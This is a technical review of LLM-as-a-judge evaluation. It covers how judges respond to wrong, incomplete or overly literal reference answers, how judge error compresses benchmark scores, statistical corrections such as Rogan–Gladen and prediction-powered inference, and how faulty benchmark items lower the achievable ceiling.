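A judge that overrules wrong references may be overconfident and overrule right ones too. *Judging Against the Reference* tested how firmly 13 judges stick to the reference they are given. It took questions from four datasets and replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. In a random swap, the replacement came from another question. For example, the reference for a question about a goalkeeper changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

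Each judge then graded two answers per question, one with the original name and one with the new name. The correct verdict was to accept whichever answer matched the reference. The largest drops in accuracy were mostly on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Correct reference | After random swap | Correct reference | After plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
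| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

(The two columns for the correct reference differ because each type of swap used its own set of questions.)

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% on this test, and GPT-4o's result after random swaps looks similar. Judges made most of their additional errors by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. Llama scored 36.2%, which is below 50%, so it must also have accepted more than a quarter of the answers that contradicted the reference.

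The judges' own knowledge seems to cause the drop in accuracy. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the wrong answer the judge had given. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which models probably know less well.

The paper tests several remedies on GPT-4o. On the science questions with random swaps, a more direct instruction reduced the drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Adding worked examples left it almost unchanged at 49.2, and asking the judge to reason step by step increased it to 66.2. With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 to 17.8 points, or to 11.8 with a majority vote over several attempts. Training judges on examples where the reference contradicts their prior knowledge might work better, but the paper only suggests this.

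The paper concludes that the failure is a fundamental limitation of LLM judges and persists as models grow. The results for GPT-5 don't support that, since its accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points on any dataset. The reasoning version of Qwen3 also did far better than the ordinary one. Models trained to reason seem to follow the reference much more reliably, even though telling GPT-4o to reason made it worse on the most absurd references.

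Ignoring the reference can also be defensible. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error among 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that researchers checked. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answered a narrower question, about who played the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate answer stated a different interpretation of the question and was correct under that interpretation. The judge disregarded the reference and accepted the candidate answer.

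### When the judge has only the reference to go on

A judge cannot rely on its own knowledge when the correct answer is something like a vehicle ID in a search result. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that decide whether each value in a tool call is right. Tool calls are the instructions that an AI agent sends to other software. In one example, an agent renting a car used the correct vehicle ID. The ID appeared 2,946 characters into the search result, but the judges' input included only the first 1,000. All four judges shown in the example rejected the ID.

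To compare seven judges fairly, the team set their thresholds so that each judge accepted 80% of all correct values. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the values were missing from their input than when they were present. The paper calls this difference the derivation gap. Much of it reflects missing information, since it is reasonable to reject an ID that appears nowhere in the input.

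The judges' results on default values are harder to explain. The user hadn't mentioned the default, but the tool's description stated it, and the judge could read that description in full. Judges still accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values visible in the conversation, even though proposed defaults were right about as often (77% against 75%). Having the necessary information in the prompt was not enough, and the judges did better when some text stated what the value should be.

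Another test hid the correct value and left a wrong one visible. The correct value outscored the visible wrong one in only 27% to 40% of comparisons, whereas a judge that accounted for its uncertainty would have given both similar scores.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DeRef, adds a second model that reads the full history without seeing the proposed value, then writes down the expected value and its source. The judge receives this text as a reference. Across four judges and three benchmarks, the chance that a correct value outscored a wrong one rose by 1 to 22 points. When the correct value was hidden, that chance rose from below 50% to above 98%.

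The reference helped more than reasoning did. With the full history available, Qwen3.8-27B scored 85.5% on this measure with neither, 90.3% when it reasoned before judging, and 96.0% when it had the reference but did not reason. Hiding the proposed value from the model that wrote the reference also mattered. When that model saw a wrong proposal, it gave the wrong value as the expected one up to six times as often as when it saw no proposal.

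A mistake in the derived reference carries over into the judge's verdicts. The team replaced the correct value in these references with a wrong one and changed nothing else. On the two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points.

A correct reference can also mislead the judge, because it names one value when another may be equally good. Two annotators checked 100 supposedly wrong values from each of two benchmarks and found two in each sample that could also have been correct. A judge that follows the reference would reject them, and the benchmark would count those rejections as successes. The study didn't test leading commercial models as judges, so it is unclear how far its results apply to them.

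### The same judges with and without the answer

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, did include leading models. Five models planned sequences of tool calls for 3,808 synthetic tasks, each worded at three levels of difficulty. Six judges marked every plan twice, once with the correct sequence in the prompt and once without. They gave 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, such as choosing the right tools and calling them in the right order. A program scored the same plans against the correct sequence, and the study measured how closely the judges' marks matched the program's:

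alignment = 1 − |program's score − judge's score|, averaged over criteria and plans.

Seeing the correct sequence improved alignment for some judges, including QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. It lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues attribute this to over-anchoring, or relying on the reference instead of examining the plan. In one example, a plan for storing cheese lacked the last of three steps. Gemini gave it full marks for the order of the steps when shown the reference, but half marks when not.

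However, Gemini gave the wrong reason for the lower mark. It cited a repeated step and missed the absent one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by the reasons they give because, in the paper's task, a judge can easily flag an error for the wrong reason.

A more serious problem with the main comparison is that a judge that always gives full marks has an alignment equal to the program's average score, which was 84.5% for Llama 3.3 70B's plans on hard tasks. Without a reference, the six judges' alignment on those plans was between 83.3% and 84.6%, no better than that of a judge that approved everything. The prompt without a reference included an instruction to give full marks by default. Gemini's alignment may therefore have been lower when it was given a reference only because it began to deduct marks, and not always where the program did.

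A control experiment fits that explanation. For Llama's plans on easy tasks, Gemini's alignment was 95.7% with no reference, 90.7% with the right one and 92.5% with one from a different task. If Gemini had compared the plans with the unrelated reference, it would have failed nearly all of them and alignment would have fallen sharply. Having any reference seems to have changed how strictly it marked. QwQ's alignment was 95.6%, 96.6% and 95.5% in the same three conditions, so it apparently used the right reference and ignored the unrelated one.

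A human check of 120 hard tasks gives better evidence of overly literal grading. One person per task reviewed the program's scores and disagreed with 7% of them. In about 16 of the 35 disagreements, the program had penalised extra parameters that the tool allowed but the reference sequence didn't contain. All six judges graded with the reference, and they agreed less with the human-corrected scores than with the program's original scores, by 2.8 to 10.2 points. The reviewers saw the program's scores before giving their own, which may have made them too ready to agree. The check also didn't cover judges without a reference, so it can't show that the reference made the six judges strict.

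Some references specify details that don't matter. In one task, two independent calculations had to come before a third. The plan listed those two in the opposite order from the reference, and the program gave it one third of the marks for sequence. QwQ gave it full marks with and without the reference. For such tasks, a key that states which steps depend on which would be better than one with a single fixed order.

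### Which failure is more likely?

Krumdick and colleagues' judges often followed wrong references, while those in *Judging Against the Reference* often did not. The difference probably depends on whether the judges could answer the questions without a reference. The first study used subtly altered solutions to difficult financial problems, and the second used short facts, many of them familiar. The tool-call results fit this explanation, since no model could work out a vehicle ID without being given it. The explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks, but it is consistent with the smaller drops for obscure people and recent facts.

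If this is right, judges are most likely to notice a wrong reference when the mistake is obvious and least likely to notice it on hard questions. People also find it hardest to write correct references for hard questions, and audits of benchmarks do find wrong ones. References therefore still need to be checked, even though a judge can sometimes overrule a wrong one.

On ordinary factual questions, incomplete references appear to be a bigger problem than judges ignoring the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared a judge's reference-based verdicts with human judgements of 624 answers. The judge wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. These errors lowered the observed score by a net 61 answers, or 9.8 percentage points.

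The paper concludes that a grader can trust a match with the reference but needs independent facts to judge a mismatch. It used 26 answers that an existing dataset had marked wrong based on its references but that annotators considered factually correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Rechecking only the rejected answers would therefore recover many correct ones with less work than rechecking every answer.

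### One reference, several references or a rubric

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested a judge on two tasks and varied the information it was given. In the first, the judge looked for factual errors in news summaries, which can be good in many different ways. In the second, it checked answers to questions with one correct answer. The table shows balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. The last figure in the right-hand column is calculated from the reported gain.

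| What the judge sees besides the output | News summaries | Questions with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For the questions, the reference helped the judge more than the source text did. Part of this advantage arises because a correct answer often repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the source (85.0%).

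For the summaries, a correct reference made the judge wrongly flag more sentences. It flagged 31% of the accurate sentences as errors when it saw only the article, and 70% when it also saw a human-written summary. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated a sentence as unsupported when the reference summary left out its content, even though the article included it. They tested one judge and one dataset for each task, but repeated runs gave nearly the same results. So when judging summaries, the judge should see the source but not a reference summary.

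Using several references suits questions with a limited number of acceptable answers. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, has three reference formats: a single answer, a list from which any one answer is enough, and a list from which the system must give a certain number. Making such a list complete is hard. During development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), its makers noticed that many models consistently gave a valid synonym that the list lacked. They had required judges to explain each verdict, which made such gaps easier to find. If several unrelated models give the same unlisted answer, it is worth checking before counting it as wrong.

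Lists don't work for long reports or essays, which need a rubric instead, but a reference still helps set the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges without a reference gave inconsistent ratings that bunched near the top of the scale. *QUEST* (2026), which trains AI research agents, has the judge score a reference report and the candidate report separately against the same rubric. The candidate can have a different structure and still score higher than the reference. Without the reference report, about half the candidates scored close to the maximum.

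*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, has three judges grade each essay with a reference solution in the prompt and takes the median score. It also has them grade three control answers for each case: the reference solution itself, the solution to another case, and a repetition of the facts. These controls give known points on the scale, as the reference baselines do for short answers.

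References can help with open-ended tasks if the judge only has to choose the better of two replies. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models as judges on five sets of human preferences, with GPT-4o writing most of the references. Average accuracy was 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with a prompt that explained how to use one. Two earlier prompts that included a reference but gave little guidance raised accuracy by only about two points over their versions without one. Telling the judge to choose the reply more similar to the reference gave 77.7%, so similarity accounted for much but not all of the benefit.

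This doesn't contradict the result for news summaries. A judge comparing two replies still picks one, even if both contain good points that the reference lacks. A judge that marks each reply separately could reject both.

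## How does judge error put a ceiling on a benchmark score, and can it be corrected?

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers (q1 = 0.95) and rejects 90% of wrong ones (q0 = 0.90). A system that answered everything correctly would score 95% on average, and one that got everything wrong would score 10%. Expected scores therefore range from 10% to 95% instead of from 0% to 100%. Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can convert a score back to the full scale. In practice, researchers have to estimate these rates from labelled answers, and the conversion can make a score less accurate if the estimates are noisy or come from a different system's answers.

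### The ceiling, the floor and the space between

The observed score counts both the correct answers that the judge rightly accepts and the wrong ones that it wrongly accepts:

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ).

A perfect system (θ = 1) has p = q1, which is the score ceiling, though faulty questions can lower it further. A system that is always wrong (θ = 0) has p = 1 − q0, which is the floor. Youden's J (q0 + q1 − 1) is 0.85 here, so measured differences between systems are 15% smaller than the real ones.

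| True accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Observed score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | +10.0 points |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 52.5% | +2.5 |
| 66.7% | 63.3% | 3.3% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 85.5% | 1.0% | 86.5% | −3.5 |
| 98% | 93.1% | 0.2% | 93.3% | −4.7 |
| 100% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% | −5.0 |

An improvement from 90% to 98% shows up as 86.5% to 93.3%, a gain of 6.8 points instead of 8.

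The same judge overstates the scores of weak systems and understates those of strong ones. The two errors cancel when a system's true accuracy θ equals (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), which is two thirds for this judge. In the example Lee and colleagues use most, q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, so the crossover is at 75%. For the legal judge, which rarely accepted a wrong answer, the crossover is at about 18%. A benchmark can therefore overstate the scores of the first systems tested and understate those of later, better ones, even if the judge stays the same.

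Near the ceiling, most of the missing points come from the judge's errors. The system that is right 98% of the time loses 6.7 points, 4.9 of them for correct answers that the judge rejected. Nearly three quarters of the system's apparent failures are therefore correct answers.

A score well above the supposed ceiling shows that the estimate of q1 doesn't apply to the system being tested. If a system scored 98% on a large test with this judge, the judge must have accepted more than 95% of its correct answers.

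### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists met this problem long before language models existed, because an imperfect screening test misstates how common a disease is. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen proposed solving the formula for the true rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

An observed score of 86.5% becomes (0.865 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 90%.

The correction is the same as rescaling a score between two reference baselines. The score of known-bad answers is 1 − q0 and the score of known-good answers is q1, so

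θ = (observed score − score of known-bad answers) / (score of known-good answers − score of known-bad answers).

METR's division by the acceptance rate for merged patches is the special case in which the score of known-bad answers is zero.

For the legal judge, with the floor at 3.2% and the ceiling at 85.0%, the correction gives

(0.621 − 0.032) / (0.850 − 0.032) = 72.0%.

The corrected score necessarily matches the human marks exactly, because the error rates come from the same answers. The correction is only useful for answers that nobody has marked by hand. *Beyond Case Law* also reports the judge's scores for GPT-4o with different legal texts in its prompt, and the same error rates can be used to correct those scores.

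| Legal texts given to GPT-4o | Observed score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 26.0% |
| Five found by a search system | 44.0% | 49.9% |
| The correct ones | 59.0% | 68.2% |

Correcting for judge error raises the benefit of having the correct texts from 34.5 points to about 42. The corrected scores depend on the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same in all three conditions. That is doubtful, because this judge tended to reject answers that were more detailed than the official one, and a system given the legal texts may well write more detailed answers.

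Without any labels, nobody can work out the true scores, however many verdicts the judge gives. Observed scores of 86.5% and 93.3% could come from the judge in the first example or from a perfect judge grading slightly weaker systems. The systems' ranking is easier to recover from right-or-wrong verdicts, as long as J is positive and the judge's error rates are the same for every system. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that with three or more grades, even unlimited verdicts may not determine the ranking, because many different patterns of confusion between grades could produce the same scores.

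The correction extends to more grades, but it requires knowing, for every pair of grades, how often the judge gives one to answers that deserve the other. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 papers on a six-point scale and a judge that avoided extreme grades. The judge gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced that count to about 265. Six grades require 30 separate rates, though, so rare grades would need many more labels.

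### How uncertain the corrected score is

Lee and colleagues estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set with m1 correct and m0 incorrect answers. The corrected score then has two sources of uncertainty, since both the n test answers and the calibration answers are samples. Its standard error is the square root of

[ p(1 − p) / n + θ² × q1(1 − q1) / m1 + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0) / m0 ] / J².

The first term comes from the test set and the other two from the calibration set. Uncertainty in q1 matters more when most answers are correct, and uncertainty in q0 matters more when most are wrong. When the judge is weak, dividing by J² makes all three terms larger and the estimate less certain.

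Suppose the judge from the first example marks 86.5% of 1,000 test answers as correct, when the true accuracy is 90%. The calibration set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 84.4% to 88.6% |
| Corrected, treating q1 and q0 as exact | 87.5% to 92.5% |
| Corrected, with both sources of uncertainty | 84.8% to 95.2% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and does not contain the true value. Treating the error rates as exact makes the corrected score look about twice as precise as it is. Lee and colleagues' full method also adjusts for small samples, which changes the last interval to about 85.4%–96.6%. They simulated a weaker judge 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of accuracy. Their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did, except near the crossover point.

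### Which answers to label

In this example, the uncertainty about q1 contributes 75% of the variance and the uncertainty about q0 only 2%. Half the labels went to incorrect answers, where they did very little good. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing the labels when the judge is fairly accurate:

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1)).

Here the ratio is 0.22, so 200 labels should cover about 164 correct and 36 incorrect answers. This narrows the interval from ±5.2 to ±4.5 points. If the observed score were 30%, the rule would give about three times as many incorrect answers as correct ones. Since the rule depends on error rates that are still unknown, the team suggests starting with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind.

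Nobody knows which answers are correct until someone has labelled them, but a random sample usually does nearly as well. Of 200 answers drawn at random from this system, about 180 would be correct and 20 incorrect, and the interval would again be ±4.5 points. The even split wastes labels. Using the judge's verdicts to choose what to label is worse, unless the calculation allows for it, because labelling mostly rejected answers would turn up too many false rejections and make the estimate of q1 too low.

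An interval of ±2 points for this system requires about 690 labels from a random calibration sample if judge verdicts are unlimited, and about 810 if there are 10,000 test answers. With 1,000 test answers, no number of labels is enough, because the test set alone contributes ±2.5 points.

Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels would give an interval less than 10 points wide for an observed score of 30%, q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7 and an even split. That looks too low, since their formula gives a width of about 13 points with 200 labels and reaches 10 points only with about 360. The example is also odd because 30% is exactly this judge's floor, so the corrected score is zero.

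### Wrong labels in the calibration set

The formula for the interval treats the human labels as correct. Suppose that 5% of the answers labelled correct are wrong. The judge in the first example would rightly reject most of them, but each rejection would count as an error, so its measured sensitivity would be 90.8% instead of 95%. The corrected score would then be 94.7% when the true score is 90%. More labels of the same quality would only narrow the interval around the wrong score.

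Some answer keys have error rates far above 5%. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* reports a check of 40 answers labeled correct in a key built with AI. The researchers judged only 23 of them correct. Most of the others were incomplete or cited the wrong clause of a regulation. A judge that flagged only the 17 faulty answers would have made no mistakes, but its sensitivity measured against the key would have been 57.5%. The study's plan had required 95% of these answers to be correct, so the researchers reported the shortfall and added an analysis without the affected cases.

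### When error rates differ between systems

Reusing one calibration set across systems avoids the expense of labelling a new one for each, but it is safe only if the judge makes the same errors on every system's answers.

Suppose systems A and B are both right 90% of the time. The judge accepts 10% of wrong answers from either system, but it accepts 95% of A's correct answers and only 92% of B's, perhaps because B phrases things less conventionally. The observed scores are 86.5% and 83.8%, a false gap of 2.7 points. Correcting both scores with A's error rates divides the gap by 0.85 (95% minus 10%), which widens it to 3.2 points. If B were right 98% of the time, the same correction would help slightly, moving the gap from 3.9 points to 4.5, against a true gap of 8. Reusing one system's calibration set for another therefore tends to make small differences less accurate, though it helps with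 large ones.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) proves this in general form. Part of the error in an uncorrected comparison comes from the shrinking of real differences, and the rest comes from the change in the judge's error rates. Correcting with the old version's error rates removes the first part and divides the second by J.

Li then measured the effect on coding agents whose patches had already been tested by running them. Three judges graded patches from 35 publicly submitted configurations of one agent on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and Li compared 20 pairs of successive versions. All three judges' error rates differed between agents, even on the same tasks with the same outcome. Reusing the older version's calibration raised the average error in a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is sampling noise, which the correction also divides by J. In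 a second dataset, of customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found an even larger failure. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key served as the ground truth. These are the biology results with Mistral Large as judge.

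| | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma minus Qwen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Sensitivity of the judge | 74.6% | 98.8% | |
| Specificity of the judge | 34.8% | 39.5% | |
| Uncorrected score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, with Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

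Gemma was the better model, but the judge rejected a quarter of its correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. The shared correction counted those rejections as real mistakes and magnified them, so Gemma received a score of 24% even though it was right 77% of the time. The interval for the difference between the two models is far from zero and wrongly favors Qwen.

These judges had a hard task because they had no reference answer. The study would also count a false rejection when a judge reasonably rejected poor reasoning that happened to end in the right letter. A judge that compares short answers with a reference should have much higher and more stable values of J.

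A milder case may be more worrying, because nothing looked wrong beforehand. On the mathematics questions, the two models were only 0.3 points apart. Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference in J included zero, so someone checking for a significant difference would have gone ahead with shared calibration. In the corrected comparison, Gemma was 8.9 points behind, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6. An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't show that sharing calibration is safe. Fiedler recommends reporting q1, q0 and J for each model with intervals, along with the difference in J.

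Lee and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which works only when researchers know what causes the judge's error rates to vary. If the rates differ between short and long answers, for example, researchers can estimate them separately for each group, correct each group's score, and average the results.

Calibrating each system separately avoids the shared error but adds noise, which can make a good ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six older chatbots by how often people preferred their replies, using 100 random splits of the labelled data. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the uncorrected scores never gave exactly the right order, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the uncorrected scores gave the right order in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%. When they increased the calibration share from 10% to 40% of the data, the correction helped GPT-4.1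 too: the corrected scores gave the right order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the uncorrected scores. A shared correction could not have changed any of these rankings, because it applies the same linear adjustment to every score.

### When J is close to zero

A judge with q1 = 0.60 and q0 = 0.50 has a J of 0.10, so its scores for a system that is always right and one that is always wrong differ by only 10 points. The correction multiplies any error in the observed score by ten.

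In the biology test, Mistral Large's J for Gemma was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the data couldn't rule out that the judge was worse than guessing on Gemma's answers. When Gemma's accuracy was corrected using the judge's error rates on those answers, the interval ran from 0% to 100%. That width is appropriate because the verdicts contained almost no information about Gemma. The shared correction obscured this problem because it relied on Qwen's J of 0.38.

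### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use the same labels avoids dividing by J. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average score on all the answers and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the labelled sample:

estimate = judge's score on the unlabelled answers + (human score − judge's score) on the labelled answers.

In the legal example, the human score was 9.9 points above the judge's, so the estimate is 62.1% + 9.9 = 72.0%. The method doesn't require identifying which kind of error caused the difference.

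A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human score on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's score on the unlabelled answers − judge's score on the labelled answers).

Here the judge's scores show whether the labelled sample happened to be easier or harder than the rest. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method. If the judge is useless, the best λ is close to zero, and the estimate is close to the average of the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ gave Gemma a lead of 14.9 points, three times the true lead but in the right direction.

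Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. One reason is that Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use the share of labelled answers that were correct, which is itself an estimate of θ.

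The next table, calculated from that paper's variance formulas, gives the number of human labels needed for an interval of ±2 points, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge in the first example.

| Method | System right 90% of the time | System right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 864 | 188 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 688 | 643 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 516 | 469 |
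| PPI++ with the best λ | 383 | 146 |

For the stronger system, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs more than three times as many labels as averaging human marks without a judge. A few hundred human labels are enough to estimate such a high accuracy precisely, but the correction also has to account for the judge's errors, which outnumber the system's. Lee and colleagues calculate that if both of the judge's error rates are 10%, their correction beats human labels alone only for systems that are right between about 17% and 83% of the time. If both rates are above about 15%, it never does. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot replies, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

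The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the calibration set has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test set. This happens when researchers collect difficult cases to study the judge, or reuse labels from an older system. Lee and colleagues simulated a system that was right 50% of the time. When 75% of the calibration answers were correct, prediction-powered inference would estimate the system's accuracy at 60%, and when 25% were correct, at 40%. Rogan–Gladen gives the right estimate in both cases, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

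PPI++ is the better choice for anyone who can label a random sample of each system's answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction is meant for labels from elsewhere, and it relies on the assumption that failed in Li's and Fiedler's experiments. Sharing labels between systems doesn't let PPI++ avoid that assumption, because Fiedler shows that PPI++ then becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

### How many labels a judge can save

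In the last table, using the judge cut the number of labels needed by more than half for the weaker system but by less than a quarter for the stronger one. This follows a general rule that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If a judge agrees with the truth no more often than the graded system is right, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

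The proof rests on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, the best possible method makes each human label worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, where

ρ² = θ(1 − θ) × J² / (p(1 − p)).

When the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the system's accuracy, ρ² can't exceed one half, so using the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

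The judge in the first example agrees with the truth on 94.5% of answers from the system that is right 90% of the time. The condition doesn't hold there, and each label is worth 2.3. For the system that is right 98% of the time, agreement is 94.9%, the condition holds, and each label is worth 1.3. Labels are worth less there because about 73% of the judge's rejections are mistakes, which makes rejections a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

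The limit assumes right-or-wrong scores, randomly chosen labels and a method that treats the judge as a black box. It also assumes that the judge's bias on the new system is unknown in advance, because someone who could safely reuse old error rates would need no new labels.

Dorner and colleagues tested how close real judges come to the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B each graded other models using their own answers as the key. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 replaced the human experts. With a judge's help, one label was worth less than two in every case except when strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting Llama 3.1 405B express its confidence instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict raised the value, but it stayed below two when the judge graded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model.

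The condition about agreement is the easiest to avoid. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four, and keeps rising as the judge improves. Dorner and colleagues' judges had to know the answers themselves, but a judge given a reliable reference answer has an easier task than the system and can be far more accurate. On the solar-cell questions, Claude Opus made so few mistakes that, by the formula, each human label would be worth roughly thirty.

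A judge usually saves fewer labels when comparing two similar systems. Both tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and only the few where they differ affect the comparison. Li shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain from using the judge is multiplied by (1 − r) / (1 − s), where r is the correlation between the two systems' results and s is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If r is 0.6 and s is zero, a judge that makes each label worth two labels without the judge for a single score makes it worth only 1.4 for the comparison. On the coding agents, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would have.

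## How much do ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys lower the ceiling?

Even an error-free judge could not give a perfect system full marks if some questions or reference answers were faulty. A review of one prominent mathematics benchmark found errors in 42% of the problems. The loss in points is usually smaller than the share of faulty items, because systems often receive credit on them anyway.

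### Three kinds of fault

Some questions have no single correct answer because they are ambiguous, contradict themselves or leave out necessary information. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The question starts with ten stalls of cows, but then a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among twenty stalls. To answer how many cows are in eight of the stalls, one must first guess which number is wrong.

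Other questions are sound, but the answer key is wrong or incomplete. For example, a question in SVAMP, another set of school problems, states that you had 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags you have. The key lists the answer as 2 instead of 14.

A check can also be stricter than the task. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a coding task about a setting that a software library ignores. To pass, the system's code has to issue a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers chose in a discussion the system has no access to. The task description doesn't mention a warning.

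### Adding faulty items to the ceiling

Let d be the share of faulty items and g the chance that a sound answer to a faulty item receives credit. A sound answer is one that a fully competent solver could give from the question as written. If the judge's sensitivity on sound items is q1, then

score ceiling = (1 − d) × q1 + d × g.

With d = 0.10, q1 = 0.95 and g = 0.20, the ceiling is 0.855 + 0.020 = 0.875, or 87.5%. The judge's errors lower a perfect system's score by 5 points, and the faulty items lower it by another 7.5, which is d × (q1 − g).

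The value of g depends on the type of fault. If a question has two equally natural readings, a sound answer matches the key about half the time, so g is about 0.5. If the key is wrong, g is close to zero, unless the judge accepts correct answers that contradict it. In the example, g would be 0.20 if 4% of all items were ambiguous in this way and another 6% had wrong keys.

The formula counts some losses twice if q1 comes from a random sample of answers that people marked independently of the key, because correct answers that the judge rejected due to a wrong key already lower q1. To avoid this, researchers can either leave out the d terms or measure q1 only on sound items.

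A system that makes the same mistakes as the key, or has memorised the key, can score above this ceiling.

OpenAI's 2024 review of SWE-bench allows a rough estimate of g. The original SWE-bench took coding tasks from open-source projects and graded solutions with the projects' own tests. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one reviewer saw a severe problem, and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

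GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. If the 500 tasks are typical of those that survived, GPT-4o must have solved about

(16 − 0.317 × 33.2) / 0.683 = 8%

of the discarded ones. Its success rate there was about a quarter of its rate on the sound tasks, which suggests a g of about 0.24 if the two groups were equally difficult. The strict filter probably discarded some sound tasks as well, in which case g was lower for the faulty ones.

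### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

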